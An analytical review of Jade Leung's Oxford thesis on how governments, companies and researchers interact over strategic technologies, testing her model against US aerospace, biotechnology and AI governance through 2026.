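# Jade Leung's thesis on who will govern artificial intelligence

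## The question Leung asked and the model she built

Jade Leung's *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* is a doctoral thesis in international relations, submitted to the University of Oxford in July 2019. Leung studies the politics of technologies that governments, companies and scientists all want for their own reasons. She builds a general model of how these groups deal with one another as such a technology matures, compares it with the histories of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States, and uses it to forecast the politics of artificial intelligence.

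Leung wrote the thesis among colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which was then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Duncan Snidal supervised it, and Allan Dafoe, the director of GovAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield examined it. Leung has worked in all three of the groups in her model. She helped to found GovAI and ran its research and partnerships, and according to GovAI's page *Jade Leung*, she later became Governance Lead at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. She then joined the British government as Chief Technology Officer of its AI Security Institute and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would leave both full-time posts at the end of September 2026. She is now Vice-Chair of the Institute and Security Advisor to the government's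 AI Taskforce, and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

### The debate about firms and states

The thesis joins a debate that began in the early 1970s, when scholars of international relations noticed how large multinational companies had become. Some concluded that states were losing power to them. Raymond Vernon, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), warned of a basic asymmetry between companies that operate everywhere and governments that rule in one place. Susan Strange later described markets as the masters of governments. The most prominent mechanism in this literature was a race to the bottom. Companies that can move their operations abroad compare what different countries offer, so each government lowers taxes or loosens rules to attract them, and in the end none can keep the policies it would otherwise have chosen.

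A second camp replied that states still had their power but used it differently. Linda Weiss wrote of "the myth of the powerless state". In this view, governments chose to open their markets, wrote new rules to do so, and handed tasks to private bodies because that suited them. Vernon himself moved some way towards this position. Ten years after his book, he listed the measures governments had taken against multinationals during the 1970s, including nationalisations, codes of conduct and an American law against bribery, and judged governments better informed and better equipped than ever.

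The central question is whether a state can take back what it has delegated. Some scholars think it can do so whenever it likes. Others agree that it can, but think few governments would, because they would fall behind economically and technologically. Leung treats the question as unresolved.

Leung's American figures partly support the pessimists. In 1960 United States military research accounted for a third of all research and development spending in the OECD, a group of rich industrial countries; by 1990 the share was a seventh. The Department of Defense accounted for 40 per cent of American research and development spending in 1987 and for less than 20 per cent in 2013. But these figures measure only money, and a state can also make law, which no company can do. Much of Leung's model concerns this shift from spending to law, in which a government has growing reason to legislate when it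 no longer pays for a technology and no longer knows most about it.

Leung narrows the debate about states and firms to one class of technology, and she adds researchers, a group that international relations had mostly neglected. Scholars who did consider researchers treated them either as "epistemic communities", networks of experts with shared beliefs who advise governments, or as professionals looking after their pay and conditions. Leung argues that researchers in a field like AI are both at once, since they depend on firms as employers and on the state as funder and lawmaker.

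### A class of technologies to compare with AI

Leung turned to history because in 2019 there was too little evidence from AI itself. By her dating, its commercial phase had begun only in 2013, and nobody could yet observe its later stages. She therefore needed older technologies that resembled AI in politically important ways. She called this class "strategic general purpose technologies" and defined it by three properties.

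The technology must have great economic value that its developers can capture directly. This excludes things like transport infrastructure, which enriches a country over decades but gives a private company little reason to build it unprompted.

The technology must bear on national security, either by giving armed forces new abilities or improving old ones, or by creating risks for the public and the state. Leung counts three sorts of risk: malicious use, accidents, and "structural" risks, which arise when competition pushes competitors into a situation none of them wanted, such as a general neglect of safety standards.

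Finally, the technology must be general purpose, with unusually broad and deep uses across the economy, like electricity or computers. Such a technology keeps opening up new lines of research long after the first products appear. It also tends to be dual-use, meaning it can serve both civilian and military ends, or do both good and harm.

Each property explains why one of the actors is involved. Profit that developers can keep attracts firms, security relevance guarantees the state's attention, and the constant need for new research keeps researchers involved. This makes the definition tidy, but it also means that Leung assumes from the start that all three actors are present, so she could not have discovered this from her histories.

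"Strategic" has other meanings in this literature. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, call an asset strategic if it is important, if firms or military services would manage it badly on their own because some of the harms or benefits fall on others, and if those effects on others favour one nation over its rivals. Even nuclear weapons may score low on this test, because states already give them their full attention.

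### Why these three cases, and why only America

Leung rated seven candidates on the three properties.

| Candidate | Generality | Value to the economy | Bearing on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | High | High | High |
| Biotechnology | High | High | High |
| Aerospace | Moderate | High | High |
| Nuclear technology | Low | High | High |
| Microprocessors | High | High | Low |
| Lasers | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
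| Nanotechnology | High | Unclear | Unclear |

She chose the three technologies with the highest overall ratings. She dropped nuclear technology because she rated its generality low, since it matters enormously but in few areas, and microprocessors because of their rating on security relevance. She attaches no numbers to the ratings, but if High counts as three, Moderate as two and Low as one, biotechnology and cryptography score nine and aerospace scores eight, one grade above microprocessors and nuclear technology.

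The low security rating for microprocessors is hard to defend. Leung's own examples of military value include information technology in command and control systems, which run on microprocessors. Ding and Dafoe point out that chips power military aircraft, electronic warfare systems and radar, and that only a small group of plants can make them. A High rating would have put microprocessors level with biotechnology and cryptography.

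Leung's definition makes it easier to justify leaving out nuclear technology, but the case would have been a useful contrast because it is the field the American government has controlled perhaps most tightly. If the same politics appeared there, generality would not be what produces them. If different politics appeared, her definition would gain support. Without a case from outside the class, her histories can show that a pattern occurs in strategic general purpose technologies, but not that it is peculiar to them.

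She set two further conditions for a case. The state had to be a leading technological power, as the United States is in AI, and the technology had to have developed from basic research into a mature industry. All three cases are American because the United States led many critical industries for much of the twentieth century, and those industries have had time to mature. American cases are also close precedents for a forecast about American AI, because the leading Western AI companies deal with the same Congress, Pentagon and body of export law (the rules that require a government licence to send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad) as American satellite makers did before them.

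Leung's selection makes it impossible to separate the effects of the technology from those of the country. A habit of the American government, such as imposing export controls when a rival appears, would show up in all three histories and look like a law of technological development. Leung dates the start of her three cases to 1957, 1953 and 1970, yet a phase of heightened contest begins in 2001 in all of them. If maturity alone drove the life cycle, technologies of such different ages would be unlikely to reach the same phase at the same time. Shocks to American politics as a whole, above all the attacks of 2001, may explain part of what she attributes to maturity. A British, French or Chinese case would have helped to tell the two apart.

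### What each actor wants

Leung built the model partly from the scholarship on firms, states and researchers and partly from what she calls "general intuition", then refined it as she worked through the histories. Because she used the histories both to shape the model and to test it, a good fit between them is weaker evidence for the model than it would be if she had fixed the model first.

Leung starts with the goals of the state, firms and researchers. The state, by which she means the national government, wants economic growth and military leadership from the technology, and protection against its risks. Firms want to maximise profit, and they care about military uses insofar as the armed forces are a market. Researchers want to pursue research, for some mixture of prestige, money and curiosity, and they generally expect to do so openly. In the model, "researchers" means people in academic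 and non-profit institutions. Elsewhere in the thesis, Leung also includes company scientists and engineers. This shift matters when she discusses AI, because many of the leading researchers work for companies.

Leung holds these goals fixed throughout, following the "strategic choice" approach in international relations, which separates actors' goals from their circumstances and explains changes in behaviour by changes in circumstances. The state's goals can conflict, however. For example, selling a technology around the world would serve growth, but keeping it at home would protect against risk. The basic model does not rank these goals, so it cannot be used on its own to predict which will take priority in a given year.

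### What each actor has, and what holds it back

Four factors determine how much each actor can achieve. Each factor can be a resource, which gives the actor leverage, or a constraint, which limits the actor.

| Factor | State | Firms | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Resource, weakening | Resource, growing | Constraint, steady |
| Innovation capacity | Resource, weakening | Resource, growing | Resource, weakening |
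| Legislative environment | Resource, growing | Constraint, growing | Constraint, growing |
| Public concern | Constraint, growing | Constraint, growing | Resource, steady |

Research funding moves from the state to firms because governments accept more risk. They will pay for work that may never yield a product, whereas private investors arrive once the prospects are clearer. Researchers depend on outside money throughout, but the conditions change with the funder. Federal grants come with legal conditions and expectations about use, while private money tends to limit basic research and open publication.

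Innovation capacity is the ability to advance the technology. Early on, it belongs mostly to expert scientists in universities and sometimes in government laboratories. Later, more of the work is turning results into products at scale. Firms do this better, and the infrastructure and proprietary technology they accumulate widen their lead.

The legislative environment is the set of rules, binding or informal, under which everyone operates. Only the state can make national law, and doing so becomes easier as the technology matures, because laws can then address specific products and institutions.

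Public concern limits governments because citizens vote, and it limits firms because members of the public are their customers and employees. Researchers can use it to their advantage because they have some claim to speak for the common good. Leung does not include civil society groups as a separate actor, and she lists this omission among her open questions. In effect, the public appears in her model only as an influence on the other actors.

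### The three phases

The life cycle begins with *emergence and promise*. Its start is usually hard to date, because the field tends to grow out of several converging discoveries, some of them decades old. Researchers see that a new area has become workable, but nobody knows what it will be good for. The state pays for most of the work, and universities and government laboratories carry it out.

The second phase, *commercialisation and proliferation*, starts when commercial interest becomes visible. The signs Leung uses are the first private firms, a rise in patents filed by researchers, and growth in private investment. Start-ups multiply, costs fall, common standards spread and supply chains cross borders. Researchers come to see themselves more as members of an international community than as employees of a particular university. Military interest in the technology also rises, often after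 its successful use in combat. Other countries build up their own capabilities, so the early leader's lead shrinks, and people begin to raise fears of misuse in public debate.

The third phase, *consolidation and contestation*, has two separate developments. Consolidation means that a few companies come to dominate, with fewer new firms and more mergers. Contestation means that friction becomes acute between the state and firms, and to a lesser extent between the state and researchers. A sudden event usually sets off contestation, such as a conspicuous failure or misuse of the technology. Public fear then rises sharply, and legislators gain the support they had lacked to regulate.

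This last transition is the least precisely defined part of the model. Its two markers, market concentration and a disaster, may give different dates, because a disaster can strike while many firms are still competing, or not at all. Because the trigger usually comes from outside, the model gives a reason to expect a turn to regulation at some point but no way to predict when.

### How cooperation and conflict follow

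Leung derives the relations between each pair of actors from their goals, resources and constraints. Two actors have a *synergy* when their goals align and their resources and constraints complement each other, for instance when one has the money that the other lacks. They have a *conflict* when their goals diverge and at least one has the means to hinder the other.

In Leung's model, the state wants the best technology for its economy and armed forces but is losing the ability to produce it, while firms have that ability and want customers. The state therefore comes to depend on commercial technology, and more so as its own laboratories fall behind and foreign competition grows. This relationship also creates two conflicts. First, firms want to sell everywhere, but the state fears that adversaries will obtain the technology or that wider use will cause accidents, and it can restrict sales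 by law. Second, the public may object when firms sell to the military, which threatens their profits. Leung argues that this second conflict appears only where firms face public scrutiny, so a company the public has never heard of can sell to the Pentagon without it.

The state and researchers begin as natural partners because the state has money and researchers have expertise. Their partnership weakens as private funding becomes available. The state also grows more worried about knowledge and skilled people moving abroad, and more willing to legislate against it, which brings it into conflict with researchers who want to publish and collaborate freely. The funding relationship between firms and researchers strengthens from the second phase onwards, as companies pay for work they hope to turn into products.

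The remaining conflict is over ethics and the social effects of the technology. Leung expects researchers to clash with firms more over time, even though researchers' capacity to innovate is weakening and their hold on public opinion is no greater than before. This is because firms become more sensitive to public concern, so the same protest can hurt them more. Conflict in her sense can therefore grow while researchers' overall influence declines, and she goes on to forecast such a decline for AI.

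Leung uses the model to predict the direction of seven trends, but not their size or speed. Six of them point upwards. This makes the model easier to confirm than it may look, because most kinds of dealing between governments, companies and scientists are likely to intensify anyway as an industry grows and more money is at stake. Only the prediction that state support for research will become less important runs against that growth.

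| Pair of actors | Kind of relation | Predicted trend | Direction as the technology matures |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and firms | Synergy | The state depends on access to commercial technologies | Stronger |
| State and firms | Conflict | The state prevents firms from spreading technologies abroad | Stronger |
| State and firms | Conflict | Firms face public backlash for selling technologies to the state | Stronger |
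| State and researchers | Synergy | The state creates a supportive environment for research | Weaker |
| State and researchers | Conflict | The state prevents researchers from spreading knowledge and talent abroad | Stronger |
| Firms and researchers | Synergy | Firms create a supportive environment for research | Stronger |
| Firms and researchers | Conflict | Researchers clash with firms over ethics and social consequences | Stronger |

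## Aerospace and biotechnology in the United States, 1953 to 2019

### State money and private satellites

Leung starts her aerospace history on 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Six weeks earlier the same type of rocket had flown as the first intercontinental missile, so the US government took the satellite as a military warning. Within a year Congress had set up the space agency NASA and a Pentagon research agency, ARPA (now DARPA). The two superpowers launched 93 per cent of all satellites up to 1990, and about 70 per cent of the satellites launched during the space race were military.

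So far this matches the model's first phase, in which the state pays for an unproven technology, except that companies were paying too. In 1959 the large telecommunications firms spent more on space research than NASA did. Hughes Aircraft used its own money to show that a satellite could stay above one spot on Earth by matching the planet's rotation, then persuaded NASA and the Pentagon to fund the rest. It launched the first such satellite in July 1963. Leung acknowledges that this departs from the usual pattern. Companies probably invested early because telephone companies already had customers for long-distance calls and knew from the start how they would use satellites.

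Congress then had to decide who should own the new network. One bill in 1962 proposed a consortium of telecommunications companies and another proposed full state ownership. The Kennedy administration's compromise became law and created COMSAT, a for-profit company with private shareholders, presidential supervision and an effective monopoly. NASA launched its satellites at cost and the State Department negotiated for it abroad. COMSAT represented the United States in INTELSAT, an international satellite consortium founded in 1964, which more than 60 countries had joined by 1970. COMSAT is a clear case of what Leung calls a synergy, because the government wanted a worldwide system built on American technology and the industry wanted a market.

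Researchers had little independent power. Most worked on missile and space programmes for the government or its contractors, and Leung finds that they identified more with their employer or country than with an international profession. They did have influence as advisers. A 1950 report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, set out the political and military uses of satellites and led to the first American programme for a strategic satellite system. Scientists also served as diplomats. In 1962 NASA's Hugh Dryden and the Soviet academician Anatoly Blagonravov agreed to cooperate on communications, weather satellites and magnetic surveys. Such projects tended to stall when governments lost interest. Arnold Frutkin, who ran NASA's international affairs, wrote in 1965 that scientists faced with a national need had behaved much like other patriotic citizens.

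### The Pentagon becomes a customer

In the second phase, which Leung dates from 1992 to 2000, the state came to rely on technology it no longer paid to develop. American forces had used satellites heavily in the 1991 Gulf War, and their demand for communications soon outgrew the military's own systems. The Pentagon leased capacity from commercial operators, which was also cheaper. In 1996, commercial revenue from space exceeded government revenue for the first time, by 53 per cent to 47.

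This reliance deepened after 2001. Military use of commercial satellites for communications rose by more than 560 per cent with the Iraq war of 2003, and by Leung's account commercial satellites came to supply about 80 per cent of the military's capacity for communications and imagery transmission. The government also came to rely on firms for launches. The space shuttle had a legal monopoly on American civilian launches until the loss of Challenger in 1986, after which President Reagan opened the market to private rockets. In 2004 DARPA became the first outside investor in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and NASA later awarded more than $8.2 billion in contracts for commercial crew flights. Of the seven trends in Leung's model, this history best supports the state's growing dependence on firms.

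The structure of the aerospace industry fits the model less well. The model puts mergers and a shortage of new firms in the third phase. But aerospace companies merged before that phase, in the 1990s, because government budgets had shrunk after the Cold War, and the third phase began with two new firms, Blue Origin in 2000 and SpaceX in 2002. Leung describes both developments but still calls the later period "consolidation".

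### The fight over satellite exports

From 1988, the US government allowed American satellite makers to use Chinese rockets. China's Long March rockets shared their boosters with its intercontinental missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology for Congress last updated in 2003. This created a risk that advice on making launches more reliable would also improve the missiles.

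After the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, Congress banned these launches unless the president granted a waiver. The industry still got most of what it wanted for several years. In August 1993 the Clinton administration halted several large satellite contracts by imposing sanctions on China for passing missile technology to Pakistan. The companies lobbied hard against the sanctions, and the administration had lifted them by October 1994. Two months later President Clinton chose the head of Hughes to lead his Export Council. In 1996 he moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department, which controls exports of munitions, to the Commerce Department, which controls dual-use goods and is generally easier for exporters to deal with.

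The affair that reversed this policy began in February 1996, when a Long March rocket exploded while carrying a satellite built by Loral, an American company. Hughes had lost a satellite in a similar accident in 1995. An insurance broker would not arrange cover for further launches without a report on the cause, so Loral chaired a review committee that included Hughes. The committee met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing, produced more than 200 pages of data and analysis, and agreed with the Chinese finding that a solder joint in the guidance system had failed. Loral admitted that the committee had given China its report before consulting the American export authorities. Hoffner (2020) points out in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* that the companies' licences covered the satellites but never the rockets. The breach therefore had little to do with the move to the Commerce Department, though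 several members of Congress blamed the move for it.

In April 1998 the *New York Times* reported that the Justice Department was investigating both companies. A House committee under Christopher Cox examined China's acquisitions of American technology over 20 years and concluded that these acquisitions had harmed national security. In the autumn of 1998, before the committee had reported, Congress voted to return satellites to the State Department's munitions list from 15 March 1999 and took away the president's power to remove them. Satellites became the only dual-use goods that a statute required the government to treat as weapons.

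According to the Congressional Research Service, Loral settled for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, settled for $32 million in early 2003. Leung dates the Loral settlement to January 2000. She writes that the investigations never produced conclusive evidence, and that the companies paid because they would need export licences in future. If so, the government's control of licences gave it leverage even in cases it might have lost in court.

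### How much the controls cost

Leung judges the effect on the industry "conclusively negative". Her main figure is the American share of the world market in satellite components, which fell from 90 per cent in 1995 to 56 per cent in 1999. She also reports that Germany's DaimlerChrysler Aerospace decided to drop its American subcontractors, and that Telesat Canada bought satellites from a French company in 2003 to avoid licensing trouble with its usual American supplier.

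The examples are better evidence than the market share. The new rules were in force for only the last nine and a half months of the period in which the share fell, so they can hardly explain most of the drop. World revenue from satellite manufacturing also fell, from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, according to the trade magazine Via Satellite (2000). The magazine said that the controls were certainly hurting American companies, but that it might be impossible to tell how much of the lost share they had caused.

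Figures for complete satellites over a longer period weaken the case further. The American share of world satellite manufacturing fell from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05, but Hoffner shows that it had climbed to 69 per cent by 2013, with the same controls still in place. He adds that the industry records revenue in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order, so the high share in the late 1990s partly reflects satellites sold under earlier munitions controls. The collapse of the dot-com boom also bankrupted several American satellite operators while the share was falling.

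The controls did cost companies some foreign sales. In a government survey published in 2007, companies reported losing $2.35 billion between 2003 and 2006 because of licensing problems, or about 1 per cent of American space revenue. They had an interest in reporting a high figure, and even so it is far too small to account for a collapse in market share. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) still cites satellites as a case in which export controls strengthened European competitors. That probably happened to some extent, but the recovery by 2013 suggests that the damage was temporary.

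The controls also hindered China less than Congress hoped. CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, a study from a Georgetown University research centre, found that they delayed but did not stop a determined rival, and became less effective as the technology became common. Pollpeter (2023) told a congressional commission that China had become a world leader in space and missile technology despite far-reaching American restrictions.

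Congress eventually changed course with a law for the 2013 fiscal year that allowed most commercial satellites to return to the Commerce Department. The change took effect in November 2014. The ban on sales to China stayed, which Hoffner thinks made the reform politically possible. Defence budgets were falling and commercial demand was growing, so the government had more reason to help the industry sell to everyone else.

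Leung's aerospace chapter does not mention this reform, although it came nearly five years before she submitted the thesis. The reform complicates her claim that the state increasingly prevents firms from spreading technology abroad as an industry matures, because the conflict peaked in her second phase and eased in her third. Her claim fits China better, since the United States kept its embargo on China and in 2011 barred NASA from working bilaterally with Chinese bodies. On this evidence, the strictness of the controls depended more on who the buyer was than on how old the technology was.

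### What Leung concludes about aerospace

Leung describes relations among the three actors as fairly stable, with strong synergies and few conflicts. The state dominated throughout because it was both the industry's regulator and an essential customer. Firms mostly went along with national goals, and she treats the dispute over satellite exports as the one exception.

Leung finds four of her seven trends in this history and marks the other three as not relevant: public backlash against firms that sell to the state, clashes between researchers and firms over ethics, and state restrictions on researchers. Excluding the last is questionable, because she reports that the 1999 rules extended munitions controls to fundamental research and academic information about satellites. She records no protest from researchers, which may be why she left it out, but conflict as she defines it does not require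 protest, and the government plainly had the means to hinder their work.

### Biologists write their own rules

In biotechnology, researchers acted first. Leung dates the first phase from 1953, when James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA, to 1979. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to combine pieces of DNA from different sources and make them work in a living cell, a technique called recombinant DNA. That summer, scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, and in 1974 a group of them called for a voluntary halt to the research.

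The halt ended after the Asilomar conference in California in 1975, where scientists agreed on physical and biological containment for risky experiments. They focused on accidents and left deliberate misuse and the wider ethics of genetic engineering off the agenda. Many also doubted that the government could write sensible rules, and hoped that their own would persuade Congress not to legislate.

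The strategy largely worked. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research that bound the scientists it funded. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, extended them to all such work in the city, which was the first American legislation on recombinant DNA. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills in 1978 and passed none, partly because researchers lobbied against them and withdrew earlier warnings as exaggerated. The scientists governed themselves with some help from the state, since the NIH could enforce the rules through its grants.

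President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development and possession, came into force in 1975. As a result, the American military had much less open interest in biotechnology than in space. Leung's model holds the state's goals constant, but in this case a treaty made one of them much harder to pursue.

### Patents bring in the companies

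Scientists founded the first biotechnology companies themselves. Boyer helped start Genentech in 1976, and by 1980 investors had put $600 million into small genetic engineering firms. Two legal changes in 1980 shaped Leung's second phase, which runs from that year to 2000. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* the Supreme Court ruled that an inventor could patent a living bacterium engineered to break down crude oil. The Bayh-Dole Act then let universities patent discoveries they made with federal money. The number of biotechnology patents granted each year rose from 1,831 in 1982 to 4,864 in 1993, and the industry's worldwide revenue rose from $8 billion in 1993 to $20 billion in 1999.

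The state thus encouraged the shift to private research through law as well as money. Leung somewhat overstates how far the shift went. She writes that from the 1980s private funders outspent the government three to one on basic research. But according to the headline of the article she cites, published in *Science* in 2017, the government's share of such funding had fallen below 50 per cent, which does not fit a private lead of that size decades earlier.

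Universities and companies developed close ties. In a 1994 survey of 210 life science companies, 90 per cent had a relationship with an academic institution. Among biotechnology faculty, 68 per cent of those without industry funding and 44 per cent of those with it thought such ties undermined the free exchange of ideas. In a survey from the 1990s, 56 per cent of companies said that the university research they supported had produced results that they kept confidential.

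The sharpest dispute was over the human genome. An international public project had agreed in 1996 to release its sequence data freely. Craig Venter's company, Celera, then set out to sequence the genome by a faster method, sell early access to subscribers and patent genes of interest. The project and Celera announced draft sequences together in June 2000. The dispute over ownership lasted until 2013, when the Supreme Court ruled in a case about genes linked to breast cancer that nobody could patent naturally occurring DNA merely by isolating it, though synthetic DNA remained patentable.

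### Security rules after 2001

Shortly after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. By 2008 the FBI had identified Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the government's own biodefence laboratories, as the sole culprit. The shock fits the model's account of how its third phase begins, though it did not come from a commercial product or a university experiment.

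Congress barred certain categories of people from possessing or transporting listed pathogens and toxins in the PATRIOT Act of 2001. A bioterrorism law of 2002 required researchers and institutions working with these agents to register. Federal spending on biodefence rose from $685 million in 2001 to over $8 billion in 2009.

The new restrictions affected foreign scientists most directly. Export rules treat the transfer of controlled knowledge to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", and the government now began monitoring student visas more closely. In the first half of 2003, visa refusals disrupted at least 24 biodefence projects at 20 universities. Foreign applications to graduate programmes in the life sciences fell by 24 per cent between 2003 and 2004, at least partly because of the restrictions.

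The government had less success in controlling what scientists published. By January 2002 it had withdrawn more than 6,500 unclassified documents on chemical and biological warfare from public access. But protests forced officials to drop a draft rule requiring scientists to get Pentagon approval before publishing unclassified work the Pentagon had sponsored. In 2005 the journal *PNAS* ignored official advice and published a model of an attack on the milk supply with botulinum toxin. The editor of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, argued that year that officials could not stop a paper they found sensitive unless they classified it.

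In 2007 the newly created National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity proposed that researchers screen their own work for results that others could easily misuse. The government adopted the idea only after a scandal over two 2011 papers, which described mutations that allowed H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between mammals. The board unanimously advised against publishing them, but scientists criticized it fiercely, and in March 2012 it voted to recommend publishing revised versions. That year the government required risk reviews for seven kinds of experiment with fifteen dangerous agents and toxins. In 2014 it paused funding for some experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous.

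These reviews applied only to institutions that took federal money. In 2017 the company Tonix announced that it had paid for the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of the extinct smallpox virus. Critics feared that the same method could be used to recreate smallpox. The review policy did not apply, because the money was private and horsepox was not on the list. Leung's model predicts that the state will turn to legislation as its share of research funding declines. Here the state kept regulating through its funding, which gave it no control over a company that did not need federal money.

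### What Leung concludes about biotechnology

Leung's clearest finding is that the state and researchers began as partners and came into conflict as fear of bioterrorism grew, much as her model predicts. Firms and the state drew closer over the same period. Between 1995 and 2005 companies won 307 biodefence grants and contracts worth $137.1 million, and from 2004 the government committed much larger sums to vaccines and treatments that had no other buyer. Many companies still kept away. A successful biotechnology firm earned a return of about 28 per cent in 2002, compared with less than 10 per cent for a major defence contractor, so the government had to offer better terms.

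Leung finds six of her seven trends in this history. The exception is public backlash against firms that sell to the state. She attributes its absence to the firms' low profile, because large companies buy the small ones before they become well known, and the public knows the large ones as makers of drugs or seeds.

Two of the six have weak support. Leung marks conflict between researchers and firms as growing, but concedes there is little evidence of it in practice, since companies seldom sue academics and many universities hold patents themselves. She also marks the state as increasingly preventing firms from spreading technology abroad, but her chapter describes no dispute with a company over foreign sales. The restrictions she documents fell mainly on universities, foreign students and journals.

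## Leung's forecasts for AI and what happened from 2019 to 2026

### Where Leung placed AI in 2019

Leung built her model to forecast the politics of AI, so she first had to judge how mature AI was. She dates its first phase from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, to 2012. From the 1960s to the 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for most American AI research, at first with almost no conditions. Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, recalled that his group did not tell DARPA how the group would use the money. Funding fell sharply in the 1970s and again around 1990, after researchers promised more than they could deliver. In the 2000s, cheaper computing, larger datasets and better ways of training neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) revived the field.

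Leung's second phase begins in 2013, and she thought AI was still in it when she wrote. The 2013 start is debatable, because AI had an earlier commercial boom. Sales of "expert systems", programs that apply hand-written rules to a specialist's problems, grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to $2 billion in 1988, and start-ups and private investors entered the field. By her own markers this was commercialisation, but she counts it as part of the first phase, presumably because the boom collapsed. She also reports that seven companies already had AI capabilities far beyond everyone else's, which resembles the market concentration of her third phase.

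Leung's model holds the state's goals constant, but for AI she lets two of them, military leadership and protection against risk, become more important. She attributes the change mainly to a 2014 Pentagon strategy that relied heavily on autonomous systems, China's rise as a competitor, and public worry about accidents.

Leung calls her forecasts "conservative by design", because they extend historical patterns and leave out exceptional events. She gives no dates or probabilities, so the forecasts are hard to refute, since a trend that has not appeared by 2026 could still appear later. She also names three ways AI might be an exception: AI companies could become richer than any before them, rivalry with China could let the government direct industry more firmly than usual, and researchers could be unusually united.

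### Law will constrain AI companies more

Leung disagreed with the many commentators who thought in 2019 that the big technology companies had become too large to regulate. In her model the state turns increasingly to law as a technology matures, and she expected competition with China and public alarm to give legislators reasons to act. The early signs were modest: Congress held its first hearing devoted to AI in November 2016, and its members introduced six AI bills in 2017 and 2018, two of them about self-driving cars.

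She returned to the subject in January 2021 on a podcast hosted by Matt Clifford, a British technology investor. According to Clifford's newsletter about the episode (*TiB 149*, Thoughts in Between), they discussed "the myth of state powerlessness" and why the biggest companies were not too big to regulate. The newsletter also contains the phrase "States win in the end", but it is unclear whether the words are hers. The thesis is more cautious, describing an uneasy balance in which the state tries to regain influence and only partly succeeds.

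Leung argued in *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (2019), the transcript of a 2018 talk, that companies were better suited than governments to solving AI's collective action problems. This view about who should govern AI is compatible with a forecast that states will assert themselves anyway.

The strongest evidence for the forecast comes from the European Union, which adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models applied from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Soares explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's client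 note *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can fine a company for refusing an information request. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks them among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over the most advanced AI.

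The Commission had already applied other laws to AI. In January 2026, it opened a formal investigation into the social network X after manipulated sexual images made with X's Grok tool appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

In the United States, whose politics Leung modelled, the evidence is mixed. President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress has resisted his efforts to block these laws, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed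 moratorium on them. But Congress has been slow to pass AI laws of its own. Age of AI's podcast episode *Who Governs AI?* describes states advancing their own transparency and safety laws while Congress debates national frameworks.

Some investors have backed the federal side. *Who Regulates AI*, a lobbying essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, counts more than 1,000 state AI bills in a single year and warns that differing state rules would burden start-ups and weaken the United States against its rivals. Most bills never become law, so the count overstates how much regulation companies face.

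Leung was therefore right that governments would constrain AI companies more, but she did not foresee which governments would do it. Her "state" is a national government, but most of the new law comes from the EU and American states. The US federal government also wants growth from AI, and since 2025 has mostly put it ahead of regulation. Leung's model does not rank the state's goals, so it would have fit the opposite choice equally well.

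### Companies will divide over defence work

Leung expected the armed forces to depend increasingly on commercial AI because companies were spending far more on research. In 2017, Amazon spent $16.1 billion on research and development, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $13.9 billion. She compared these figures with the $5.3 billion for autonomous and unmanned systems in the 2019 federal budget. The comparison is rough, since the company figures cover all research and not only AI, but companies did spend more, and the gap has probably widened.

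In 2019 many people expected the leading companies to refuse military work, mainly because of Google's experience with Project Maven. The Pentagon had set up the project in 2017 to speed its use of AI, and one of its first tasks was to analyse drone footage automatically. After the press revealed in March 2018 that Google was a contractor, more than 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, then published principles that ruled out AI weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract, partly because of those principles.

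Leung predicted that the industry would split over military work. Famous companies might refuse it on ethical grounds, while those less visible or less sensitive to public opinion would accept it. She could already name willing sellers, including BAE Systems, Raytheon and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, which had won an AI contract worth $886 million. Anduril, a new defence company, had begun working on Maven.

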